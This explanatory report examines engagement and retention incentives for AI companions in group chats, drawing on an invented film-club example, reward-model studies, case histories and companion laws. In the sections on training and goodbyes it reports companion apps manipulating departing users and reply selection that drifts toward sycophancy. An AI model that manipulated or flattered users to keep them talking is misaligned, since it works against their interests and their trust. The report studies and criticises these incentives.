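# Engagement incentives for AI companions deployed to groups and communities

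## What a group companion is and what retention means

A group companion is a conversational AI with a lasting persona that posts alongside the human members of a shared space, such as a Discord server, a class chat or a club's message thread. One-to-one companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI came first, and their makers care a great deal about retention, roughly the share of users who come back. A company that moves a companion into a group will probably measure retention there too.

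In this invented example, a film club has forty members on Discord, and nobody has posted since Tuesday. On Thursday evening Juno, an AI character that the club's organiser added a month ago, asks what people made of the ending of last week's film. One member, Mara, answers, and Juno replies within seconds with a joke and another question. The two keep exchanging messages until ten o'clock. Two other members read along, and one leaves a laughing emoji. The channel has 31 new messages, 16 from Juno and 15 from Mara, which makes this the club's busiest evening in weeks even though no member wrote to another.

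Shapes is an app that puts AI characters into group chats with people. In an April 2026 press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online, the company said, based on its own research, that group chats die because nobody wants to post first. Its characters start conversations, choose whom to message and "will always acknowledge and respond". Shapes has more than 400,000 monthly active users, according to Roya News' *Shapes app brings humans and AI together in group chat conversations* (2026).

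The host is the person who brings the bot into a group. In the film club that is the organiser; elsewhere it might be a teacher or a moderator. The vendor is the company that makes or runs the bot. Engagement is counted activity, meaning messages, replies, reactions and time spent. Retention is the share of people, or of groups, still active after a stated time. Juno's Thursday raised engagement. Its effect on retention depends on who opens the channel next week. You couldn't tell from either number that Mara spent the whole evening talking to software.

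### Neighbouring kinds of bot

A one-to-one companion has the persona but only one user at a time. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, a general assistant answers and the session closes, whereas a companion keeps its character and the relationship continues. Even so, when Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, only about 12% had first come for companionship, while 31% had come out of curiosity about the technology.

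A command bot sits in a group but has little or no personality. When a member types an instruction, the bot rolls dice or plays a song, then does nothing more until the next instruction. A moderation filter checks posts against rules and removes or flags the ones that break them, and it can do this without conversing.

Real bots can fit more than one of these categories. Many communities run bots that both moderate and entertain, according to *Fictional Worlds, Real Connections* (2023), and a moderation filter with a name and a stock of jokes already has part of a persona. General assistants are even harder to classify. OpenAI began piloting group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, allowing up to 20 added people, though Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted that most users still preferred to talk to an AI alone. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, opened Wabi to the public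 in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026) describes it as a shared assistant that plans trips and makes calendars inside a group's chat.

Neither vendor calls its product a group companion, but members may use it as one. Linthicum (2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" in *AI Companions*, a report produced with a Stanford-led team after a workshop co-organised with Anthropic. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A host can therefore learn more from how members use a bot than from its label. If they greet it, confide in it and ask where it has been, it is a companion, even if the vendor sells it as a planner.

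### Counting who comes back

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) defines day-X retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Suppose 200 people first talk to a bot on 1 March. If 80 of them use it on 2 March, day-1 retention is 40%. If 50 use it on 8 March, day-7 retention is 25%, and if 24 use it on 31 March, day-30 retention is 12%. Someone who uses the bot every day except 8 March counts toward day-30 retention but not day-7 retention.

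Other companies count differently. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) uses "D7" for any return during the first seven days. By that definition, if 110 of the 200 people came back at least once that week, the same bot has a day-7 retention of 55%. A host comparing two vendors' figures should first ask how each vendor defines the term.

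Counting groups instead of people also changes the retention rate. If the 200 people are in 20 clubs of ten, the 24 who are active on day 30 might all be in three clubs or be spread across all 20. If a club counts as active when at least one member is, group retention is 15% in the first case and 100% in the second, though the same 24 people are active in both. That rule is too generous for a group's retention target.

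### Training a companion on what users do

Irvine and colleagues worked at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters who play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Their 2023 paper is dated, since its models are tiny by current standards, but it explains the method clearly. They took a version of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, that had extra training on novels. They left that model unchanged and tuned a second, smaller model that graded its replies.

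1. Log the conversations. Chai assembled 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, with a record of how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether the user pressed the button for a different reply.
2. Label the replies. Under one rule a reply was good if the user kept talking. Under another it was good if the user did not regenerate it, and a stricter rule required both. Users supplied these labels simply by using the app, so Chai did not have to pay anyone to rate replies.
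3. Train a reward model. A GPT-2 model read the recent conversation together with a reply and learned to estimate P(good | reply, conversation so far), the probability that the reply would earn the label.
4. Choose by score. At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

Irvine and colleagues used return visits only as the outcome of the experiment; these labels don't include whether the user came back the next week. They gave separate cohorts of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none, and tracked them for thirty days. Their retention tests required at least 10,000 users per group. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

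| A reply counted as good if the user... | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| did not regenerate it | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so longer chats and returning users are evidently different targets, even for one person and one bot. The percentage gains are relative. A gain of 30.3% on the 12% in the March example would mean about 31 people on day 30 instead of 24. Chai published no absolute rates, the margins of error are as large as about 4.5 points either way, and the paper still has "X%" in a few places where a number should be. Other versions of the reward model lengthened conversations by as much as 70%.

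*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, measures retention and engagement separately and defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. Meta has since run a similar loop at far larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, and signals such as whether the user continued within ten minutes helped select training examples. In week-long randomised tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, the amount of activity among those who used them.

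The eighth is instructive because the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but depth then fell by 2.9% among real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the chatbot to the reward model, and they now aim to keep that win rate below 65%.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to training directly on whether users return. They work on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, and their model predicts 39 signals about what a user will do next, including whether the user returns within a set number of days. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by the return predictions alone raised forecast retention by 0.78 percentage points, while using a weighted mix of 26 signals raised it by 1.54 points. A single reply barely changes the odds that someone comes back next week, so competing drafts get nearly identical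 return scores and the choice between them is close to random.

In the same comparison, choosing replies solely by whether the user would agree with the bot gained 1.47 points, almost as much as the full mix. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy. They think the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed less distress because they disclosed less, not because they felt better. These gains are forecasts about simulated users, and the team trusts their ranking more than their sizes. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 real users per arm, the full mix raised day-1 retention by 2.15 percentage points and the any-return D7 figure by 2.60.

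### What the apps reply to a goodbye

A reward for keeping people talking should matter most when they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers coded the app's next reply, for 200 replies per app. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something worth staying for, implied that the bot would suffer, or ignored the goodbye.

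By that standard, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, as were 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. De Freitas and colleagues give an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31.2%. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt.

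*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, treats the absence of such manipulation in Flourish as evidence that it is a design choice. Flourish does show that a companion can work without manipulation. But the audit looked only at outputs, so it cannot show whether a vendor wrote clingy goodbyes into a character or training happened to favour them. Chai's result also complicates the review's interpretation. Chai published an engagement-trained reward model in 2023 but had the lowest rate of the five, though its 2025 system may share little with the 2023 one.

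De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After the hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60. The hook added about 80 seconds and three messages, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" is so large partly because the baseline is close to zero. Curiosity explained the effect of that hook, and anger explained much of the extra typing across the tactics, while enjoyment explained none of it. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

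A longer session does not mean that the user will return. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. On a 100-point scale, the neutral reply scored 46, a reply in which the bot grabs the user's arm scored 74, and the "one more thing" hook scored 43, about the same as neutral. These are stated intentions about a fictional app, so they cannot show whether real users would return on day 30. They do suggest that the most effective hook makes users no more likely to quit than a neutral reply would, which leaves a vendor little commercial reason to drop it.

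Companion apps' engagement tactics extend beyond goodbyes. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed script to examine five popular companion apps and found design patterns in all of them that serve engagement or revenue at the user's expense. The evidence that such designs cause harm is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists conversation prolongation among the risky features, but finds little scientific evidence of a causal link to harm across a population. Linthicum's Stanford report also leaves the net effect of companions open, but asks companies to resist incentives to maximise engagement.

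### When several people share the bot

All of these studies assume one user and one bot. In a group, a reply to one member is also a message to everyone who reads the channel. *CASS* (2021), on an older support chatbot in an online health community, describes effects on members who had never interacted with the bot directly. A group bot also needs a rule for when to speak. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Party Conversational Systems* (2017) uses the term "dyadic chatbot" for one that tries to answer every message it receives. This works with a single user, but it works in a group only if the bot responds only to messages that mention its name.

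In a group, the bot also affects members who didn't choose it. A member who returns may be returning for the other members, and time spent with the bot may or may not reduce time spent with them. Even "the user kept talking" becomes ambiguous. Juno's next question might draw another fifteen answers from Mara, or it might start an argument between two members who have not spoken in a month and who forget that Juno is there. A label that checks only whether more messages followed would score both cases the same.

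## Who gains when a group keeps using the bot

After Juno's conversation on Thursday evening, the vendor could count an active user and an active group, and the organiser no longer had to worry about a silent channel. But most of the club got repeated notifications about a conversation they weren't in. If all forty members had notifications switched on, Juno's 16 messages alone triggered 640 notifications.

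A host can work out who is in which position before installing a bot, or while judging one that is already running:

1. List the parties. There are usually four: the vendor, the platform (the company whose chat service the group uses), the host and the members. Sometimes one company is both vendor and platform.
2. Write down what each of them gains if the channel gets busier. "Engagement" is too vague an entry, but "subscriptions" or "less work starting conversations" will do.
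3. Write down what each of them loses if the channel gets busier.
4. Next to each loss, write what that party could do about it.

Members need two rows, because those who talk to the bot and those who don't will have different entries. For the film club, assuming that Juno's vendor sells subscriptions and trains on conversations, the list might look like this:

| Party | Gains from a busier channel | Loses | Can respond by |
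|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Active users, subscriptions, training data | The computing cost of every reply | Limiting replies or closing the product |
| Platform | More time spent in its app | Goodwill, if users complain of spam; possibly business, if the vendor is a rival | Blocking the bot |
| Host | A channel that looks alive, less work starting conversations | Time spent on complaints, and on moving the group if the bot closes | Removing the bot |
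| Members who talk to the bot | Company, answers, jokes | Time they might have spent with other members, some privacy | Stopping |
| Members who don't | Perhaps a livelier channel to read | Attention, and privacy if the bot reads everything | Muting the channel or leaving the club |

The organiser chose Juno and can remove it in a minute, but the members in the last row, who gain the least from it, can avoid it only by giving up part of the club. Someone who mutes the channel because of Juno also misses Mara's messages. The organiser may never hear about this, since people who have muted a channel don't complain in it.

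The vendor's gain also grows with the size of the group. When ChatGPT introduced group chats, Axios pointed out that every friend a user adds is a possible new user. OpenAI and a smaller competitor, Continua, could train future models on the conversations, though both promised to remove identifying data first. A host who adds such a bot recruits users for the vendor and gives it other people's messages, usually without thinking of it that way.

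### XiaoIce in WeChat groups

A platform can act on its own interests and remove a bot before a group's members decide whether to keep it. Microsoft launched XiaoIce (Xiaobing in Chinese), a companion chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, in China in May 2014, and it spread through group chats on Tencent's messaging app WeChat within days. According to China Daily's *Microsoft tries again with chat robot Xiaobing* (2014), 1.5 million WeChat groups added it. The South China Morning Post reported that Microsoft had released 100,000 copies of the bot as separate WeChat accounts and that Tencent deleted almost all of them. Tencent blocked the bot three days after launch according to China Daily, or six days after according to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014).

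Tencent alleged that the bot collected birthdays, phone numbers and addresses, which Microsoft denied. The two companies also had a commercial reason to disagree. XiaoIce's head developer told Gao (2014), in *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot*, that Microsoft wanted to use the bot to enter mobile search by delivering search results inside WeChat to phones without Bing installed. The groups wanted something amusing to talk to. Microsoft complained to Gao that Tencent shut the accounts down without notice while the companies were still in talks, so probably no one consulted the groups.

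Microsoft's measure of success for its chatbot XiaoIce shows what a vendor may want from a companion. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system optimised for conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between the chatbot and a user in one sitting. XiaoIce averaged 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lists a single session in China of 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, and treats such long sessions as evidence of the bot's value in people's daily lives. A user may get less out of a session that long than the metric implies.

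A chatbot can temporarily raise its conversation-turns per session (CPS) by answering everything with "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but people soon stop coming back to it. Booking a ticket quickly shortens the current conversation but builds trust for later ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged CPS over millions of users and periods of one to six months, so that tricks that drive users away would lower the score.

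That defence is reasonable for one user and one bot, but it doesn't work for a group, because a turn between two members adds nothing to CPS, however long the measurement period. Microsoft had a way to identify such turns, since XiaoIce's software included a classifier that judged whether a user was talking to the bot or to other people.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate XiaoIce's success with a user who began by testing its functions and, about two months later, preferred it whenever he needed someone to talk to. They had designed it to do this, and it may have been good for him. If he had belonged to the film club, though, the other members would have had some reason to mind that he preferred talking to the bot.

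### Yuanbao Pai and the billion-yuan giveaway

In early 2026 Tencent's assistant app Yuanbao introduced Yuanbao Pai, a feature that lets people create or join groups with an AI as a member. Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, said the bot could answer questions, summarise the chat, lighten the mood and run fitness or study check-ins. Wu cited low retention among AI apps as part of the background, and wrote that Tencent was also testing ideas it might later add to WeChat. At the same time, Tencent gave Yuanbao users 1 billion yuan (about $138 million) for the Lunar New Year (Cheng, 2026, *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition*).

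The giveaway rewarded people for posting in groups. Users earned another draw each time someone claimed money through their link, up to 30 times, according to 刺猬公社's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. The extra draws went to the person who posted the link rather than to the group that received it. Ma's *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations* (2026) described links flooding work, family and neighbourhood chats, and groups removing members who broke their rules on spam. Some people set up separate groups just for swapping links, to keep them out of their usual chats.

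On 4 February WeChat stopped the links from opening directly in its app, citing complaints from users. By then Yuanbao had led Apple's free-app chart for four days, 刺猬公社 noted. WeChat and Yuanbao belong to different divisions of Tencent, so "Tencent" is too coarse an entry for the table of interests, since the division that needed new users gained from the links while the one that ran the chat app got the complaints.

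Tencent said Yuanbao had more than 50 million daily users and 114 million monthly users by 18 February, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Yuanbao App Achieves 50 Million Daily and 114 Million Monthly Active Users*. After the giveaway ended, monthly users fell to 37.33 million by September, down 25.1% on the previous quarter, according to 网易's *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026), a NetEase commentary that cites an unnamed monitoring firm. That quarterly fall implies about 50 million users three months earlier, so the app was still losing users well after the holiday. Caixin Global's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026) reports nearly 33 million monthly users in September 2025, before the giveaway.

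On these numbers, Yuanbao lost about two thirds of its peak audience and ended with roughly 4 million more users than a year earlier. The exact sizes are doubtful because Tencent counted the peak itself and an outside firm counted the later figure, but the direction is clear. The data company MoonFox also saw a short surge followed by a decline, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the app had fallen short of expectations. Tencent had substantially cut its spending on Yuanbao and turned from adding users to improving the product, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

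The figures don't show whether people want an AI in their group, because they cover the whole app, and most of its users may never have opened Pai. Cash brought people to both this app and Alibaba's assistant Qwen, and many of them left when it ran out. Qwen's daily users rose from 7.07 million to 73.52 million during its own New Year campaign, then fell to about 40 million once the campaign ended, according to 钛媒体's *从硅谷到春晚*.

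Ma's explanation, published on 2 February before anyone knew the outcome, is specific to groups. People already had their family, work and hobby groups on WeChat. One person can try a new app alone but can't move a group there unless everyone else agrees to move too. Paying each individual doesn't solve that problem. The logic seems right to me, though only figures for Pai's own groups could confirm it.

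Tencent may still have gained something from the experiment. In May 2026 WeChat added a way to summarise a group's messages by forwarding them to Yuanbao, according to DoNews' *元宝*, a page of headlines about the app. Summaries had been one of Pai's functions. But 财新网's *腾讯二季度利润增速大幅下滑 投入AI产品拖累业绩* (2026) reported that spending on AI products sharply slowed Tencent's profit growth in the second quarter. A club that had moved to Pai in February, by contrast, would by November have depended on an app whose owner was cutting the budget.

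### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI was both vendor and platform for ChatGPT's group chats. It piloted them in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan in November 2025 and began a worldwide rollout a week later. OpenAI said in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that the purpose was to make it easy for people to collaborate with each other and with ChatGPT, and its examples were trips, dinners, garden designs and work outlines. The market research firm eMarketer also saw a commercial benefit, because a product that people use together is harder for any one of them to leave.

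Each ChatGPT reply counted against the allowance of the person it answered, while messages between people did not count. ChatGPT could also join in without a mention, so a reply that nobody had requested could use some of a member's allowance. If anyone under 18 took part, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for the whole group. OpenAI kept members' personal memories out of the chat and created no new ones from it. This protected members' privacy but also meant that ChatGPT carried nothing about the group into later conversations.

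Less than eight months after the launch, OpenAI began closing the feature. From 9 July 2026 nobody could create or join a group chat, and existing chats were to become read-only. OpenAI said in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it was simplifying the product and would apply what it had learned to "experiences that can serve more people over time". It gave no usage figures, so the closure could mean that few groups used the feature or that it no longer fitted the company's plans.

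The timing slightly favours the second explanation. That same week, OpenAI announced it was ending its Atlas browser, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the company as cutting side projects to focus on productivity. OpenAI's newer shared tools also work differently. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, people who edit a shared Page each use their own ChatGPT, and an agent that Pro users can text exchanges messages with only one person.

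OpenAI advised groups that were still active to decide where to continue before their chat became read-only. The groups kept their history, but whoever had brought them there had to do the work of moving them. A host can limit this work by adding the bot to a space the group already uses, so the group still has somewhere to talk if the vendor stops supporting the bot.

### What developers promise about engagement

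A host can't see a vendor's internal targets, but two of the largest developers publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted and caring person is. People return to such a person because they get something of value, not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec, which discourages behaviour that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

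Both standards are stricter than "the user kept talking" and would rule out the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Both also concern how a model treats an individual. Anthropic's constitution allows for several users in one conversation and lets the business deploying Claude specify which users have authority over which subjects. These provisions cover who may give the bot instructions, but not what it should do when it is good for one member and bad for the group.

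Even if Juno runs on a model that follows these rules perfectly, the club's members can stop writing to one another. Mara enjoyed her evening, would endorse it on reflection, and has plenty of friends outside the club, so Juno has done nothing wrong by her. The same could be true of five other members who have similar evenings. A host who wants the bot to avoid drawing members away from one another has to say so in its instructions, and shouldn't assume that the developer already has. These documents also don't bind a vendor that trains its own model, as Chai did.

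### Whether companion laws cover a shared bot

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, and some bots confined to a video game. The definition doesn't require the user to be alone with the bot, so it probably covers a persona like Juno's, though probably not a planner that a group uses only to book restaurants.

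The duties fit a group less well. The operator must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. In a class chat, Juno could post every few minutes for three hours without any one pupil talking to it for more than ten minutes, and it isn't obvious whether the three hours are counted for each pupil or for the whole chat. An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that restriction. The law therefore lets a vendor pursue whatever retention target it likes.

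The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the companion platform available to users. A teacher who adds a vendor's bot to a class chat is probably not the operator, but a teacher who builds a bot and runs it for other people might be, and should get legal advice before assuming the duties don't apply.

China's rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the text quoted in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (甄, 2026), a *Southern Metropolis Daily* report, they apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction while simulating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. This definition doesn't depend on the number of users. Educational and workplace assistants are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so a study bot that pupils confide in could lose the exemption.

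Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality. One child's membership in a mixed-age club could therefore affect which bot the host can use. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a humanlike service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

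Yuanbao withdrew its custom AI characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would remove theirs on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Doubao called the change a product adjustment, though the shared date suggests that the rules played a part. Many users received the notices on 4 July, eleven days before the removal. Qwen told its users to copy or export any settings and conversations they wanted to keep, because they would lose access to both.

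## Writing a retention target for a group instead of one person

Neither California's law nor the developers' published standards set a retention target for a whole group, so a host who wants one will have to write it. If the host scores replies as the one-to-one apps do and adds up the scores across users, the total can rise while the group gets worse.

### Why individual scores don't add up

When Juno answers Mara in the film club, only Mara's reaction counts toward the score. If Mara enjoys the answer and comes back the next day, but two other members mute the channel because of it, the method records one success and no failures.

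Juno's answer can also replace a member's. Suppose Mara asks which of a director's earlier films to watch first. Tomas has seen them all and would have replied after dinner, but Juno posts a good list within seconds, leaving Tomas with nothing to add. Mara gets what she wanted, but Tomas loses a chance to be useful and the two of them miss a conversation. The chat log doesn't show this loss because Tomas never wrote his reply.

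People also leave because other people leave. In *Cascading collapse of online social networks*, Török and Kertész (2017) studied iWiW, a Hungarian social network that lost its users to Facebook. They measured the share of each user's friends who were still active when that user last logged in. Users with fewer than 130 friends most often left while about 90% of their friends were still active, so their reasons probably had little to do with their friends. Users with more friends most often left when about 45% remained. Friends may simply have switched to Facebook at around the same time, which would explain part of the pattern. But a simulation matched the decline well when people became inclined to leave once roughly half of their ten or so closest contacts had gone, and matched it badly without that effect.

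If that is right, a club can lose several people with little effect on the rest and then lose many at once. A sum of individual scores weights every departure equally, whether the person leaving is a silent reader or the one member everybody talks to.

Total activity has a different weakness, because a few people can keep it high. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) found that 20% of Reddit users wrote 84% of the comments in 2021, and that about half of users commented only once in a month. If the film club were that lopsided, eight members would write 84% of the messages. Half of the other 32 could leave and the total would fall by only about 8%. The club is probably less lopsided, since activity on Reddit is more concentrated in larger communities.

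A total can also hide a change in who does what. After ChatGPT's release, people who had mainly answered questions on the programming site Stack Overflow gave fewer answers, while those who had mainly asked questions gave more, according to *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026). The askers' answers became more similar to AI-generated ones, and users accepted them less often. ChatGPT was outside that community, but a bot inside one could cause a similar shift, with experienced members posting less as others post more.

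### Members, the group and the bot's place

Retention in a group can refer to the members, the group or the bot. Member retention is the number of people who are still active. For a single host, group retention is whether the group is still going. Bot retention is whether the group still has the bot and uses it.

These can move in different directions. If the film club replaces half its members in a year and still discusses a film every week, the group has survived with 50% member retention. If all forty members stay but lose interest in Juno, only Juno has lost its place, and the organiser may not mind. The bad outcome for the host is that most members leave while Mara still talks to Juno every evening. Juno has then kept its place, and a vendor that counts a group as active when one person is active won't notice a problem.

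*Are All Successful Communities Alike?* (2019) compared four measures of success in online communities: growth in members, retention of members, survival of the community and volume of activity. The measures were not very highly correlated, and different early behaviour predicted each one. Headcount can't replace any of them, because, as *How growth & time affect online communities* points out, a group's size can stay steady while its members change.

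A host shouldn't try to maximize member retention, either. AcaWiki's *Membership Turnover and Collaboration Success in Online Communities*, a summary of research on Wikipedia, reports that moderate turnover can be best for collaboration, though this may not hold elsewhere. A film club whose members never change may run out of new opinions. In a school class, retention shows almost nothing about the bot, since pupils have to attend whether or not they like it.

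### What people are attached to

Yuqing Ren, Robert Kraut and Sara Kiesler, who study online communities, distinguish attachment to a group as a whole, including its character and purpose (identity-based), from attachment to particular members (bond-based). *Building Member Attachment in Online Communities* (Ren, Harper and colleagues, 2012) uses the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, as an example of identity-based attachment, since its members may know few other members but identify with the cause. Fraternity members' attachment is partly bond-based, because their friends are there. A person can have both kinds of attachment to the same group.

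A group's name, a shared purpose and a rival group strengthen identity-based attachment. Personal conversation and repeated contact with the same people strengthen bonds between members. Off-topic chat also strengthens those bonds but weakens attachment to the group as a whole, according to HCL's *Encouraging commitment to online communities*, which summarises a book chapter by Ren, Kraut and Kiesler. Jokes from a bot like Juno could weaken that attachment by drawing talk away from films, without bringing any two members closer.

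The theory's main prediction is that people attached to the group will stay as individual members come and go, while people attached to their friends will be at risk of leaving when those friends do. The evidence is better for attachment in general than for this difference.

In 2007, Ren and her colleagues ran a six-month experiment with 4,818 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They sorted everyone into ten groups. Some users saw their group's tastes, activity and ranking against the other groups. Others saw profiles and recent activity of individual members, and a control group saw the old site. The group features raised visits by 44% and the individual ones by 11%, but neither kept people using the site for longer. Only 2% of participants used the new messaging features, so the experiment hardly tested bonds formed through conversation. The individual features also seem to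 have discouraged established users, who visited 4.2 times on average, compared with 4.8 in the control group.

In *Increasing Commitment to Online Communities by Designing for Social Presence*, Farzan, Dabbish and colleagues (2011) gave each of 931 players one of four designs of a Facebook version of Tetris. Players who saw only their own scores kept playing for 3.0 days on average. Those who saw their teammates played for 5.3 days, those who saw their team competing against other teams for 7.4, and those who saw both for 6.3. The differences among the three social designs were not statistically significant. Even a weak sense of other people roughly doubled how long players stayed, but playing Tetris for a few extra days is very different from remaining a member of a club.

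*your feelings of connecting to a group can predict your future behavior*, from GroupLens, studied Wikipedia editors who joined WikiProjects, groups that improve articles on one topic. A one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of editors' bonds correlated with a 9% lower likelihood of leaving, and the same increase in identification with the topic correlated with 17% more edits. In experiments with paid online workers, Tausczik, Dabbish and Kraut produced the two kinds of attachment in different ways but found no evidence that they had different consequences (*Building Loyalty to Online Communities though Bond and Identity-based Attachment to Sub-groups*). In the first experiment, though, the workers spent only two five-minute sessions in groups of three, which is very little time to make a friend whose departure would matter. More usefully for hosts, the same experiment found that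 talking to teammates created attachment and merely seeing their names did not. If members remain just names in a list to each other, Juno's conversations are unlikely to build much attachment among them.

A group companion adds a third possible attachment, to the bot itself. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companions, and users described the change as the loss of a partner. *Me and My Bot* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "It's hurting like hell." Those were one-to-one relationships, and the company had changed the bots' behavior without removing them. A host should therefore expect that a vendor's update could have some of the same effects as removing the bot.

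If the theory extends to bots, it makes these predictions for the film club:

| A member is attached to... | If a close friend leaves the club | If Juno leaves the club |
|---|---|---|
| The club as a whole | Stays | Stays, unless Juno has become part of what the club is |
| Particular members | May leave too | Stays as long as those members do |
| Juno | Stays | Leaves, or follows Juno elsewhere |

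The exception in the top row matters if Juno is a kind of mascot, with years of running jokes behind it. The rows can also interact. If Mara comes for Juno and Tomas comes for Mara, the club may lose both of them by removing Juno. *The role of founders in building online groups* found that Facebook groups were more likely to fail if the founder was the only administrator or had ties to every member. A club could face a similar risk if its bot starts every conversation.

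### A worked example

The example below is invented, including all its numbers. Suppose that a member's chance of returning next month is:

chance of return = 0.5 + 0.1 × A + 0.2 × H

A is the share of posts that a member or the bot answers, and H is the share that a member answers. Half of the members would return even if no post got an answer. An answer from a member counts three times as much as an answer from the bot alone, because it raises both A and H.

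Some evidence supports including replies. In *Analyzing & Improving Online Communities*, Kraut (2007) analysed more than 200,000 messages from almost 25,000 newcomers to 99 discussion groups on Usenet, an early internet forum. Newcomers were much more likely to keep taking part if their first posts got replies, especially friendly ones. But the people who attract replies may be the ones who would have stayed anyway, and the Usenet data don't measure how much less a bot's reply is worth than a person's, so the weights of 0.1 and 0.2 are guesses.

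| Situation | A | H | Chance of return | Expected to return, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 60% | 60% | 0.68 | 27 |
| Bot answers every post, and members answer half as many | 100% | 30% | 0.66 | 26 |
| Bot answers only the posts that members left unanswered | 100% | 60% | 0.72 | 29 |
| The host removes the bot that answered everything, and members' answers stay at 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.59 | 24 |

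Suppose each post can get at most one answer from a member and one from the bot. Without a bot, 100 posts get 60 answers. With the bot that answers everything, they get 130, of which only 30 come from members. Replies more than double, while retention falls by two percentage points. In a club of forty, that is less than one person, and no organiser would notice. The larger loss appears only when the bot is removed. Members might start answering again after a while, but the host would have to switch the bot off to find out.

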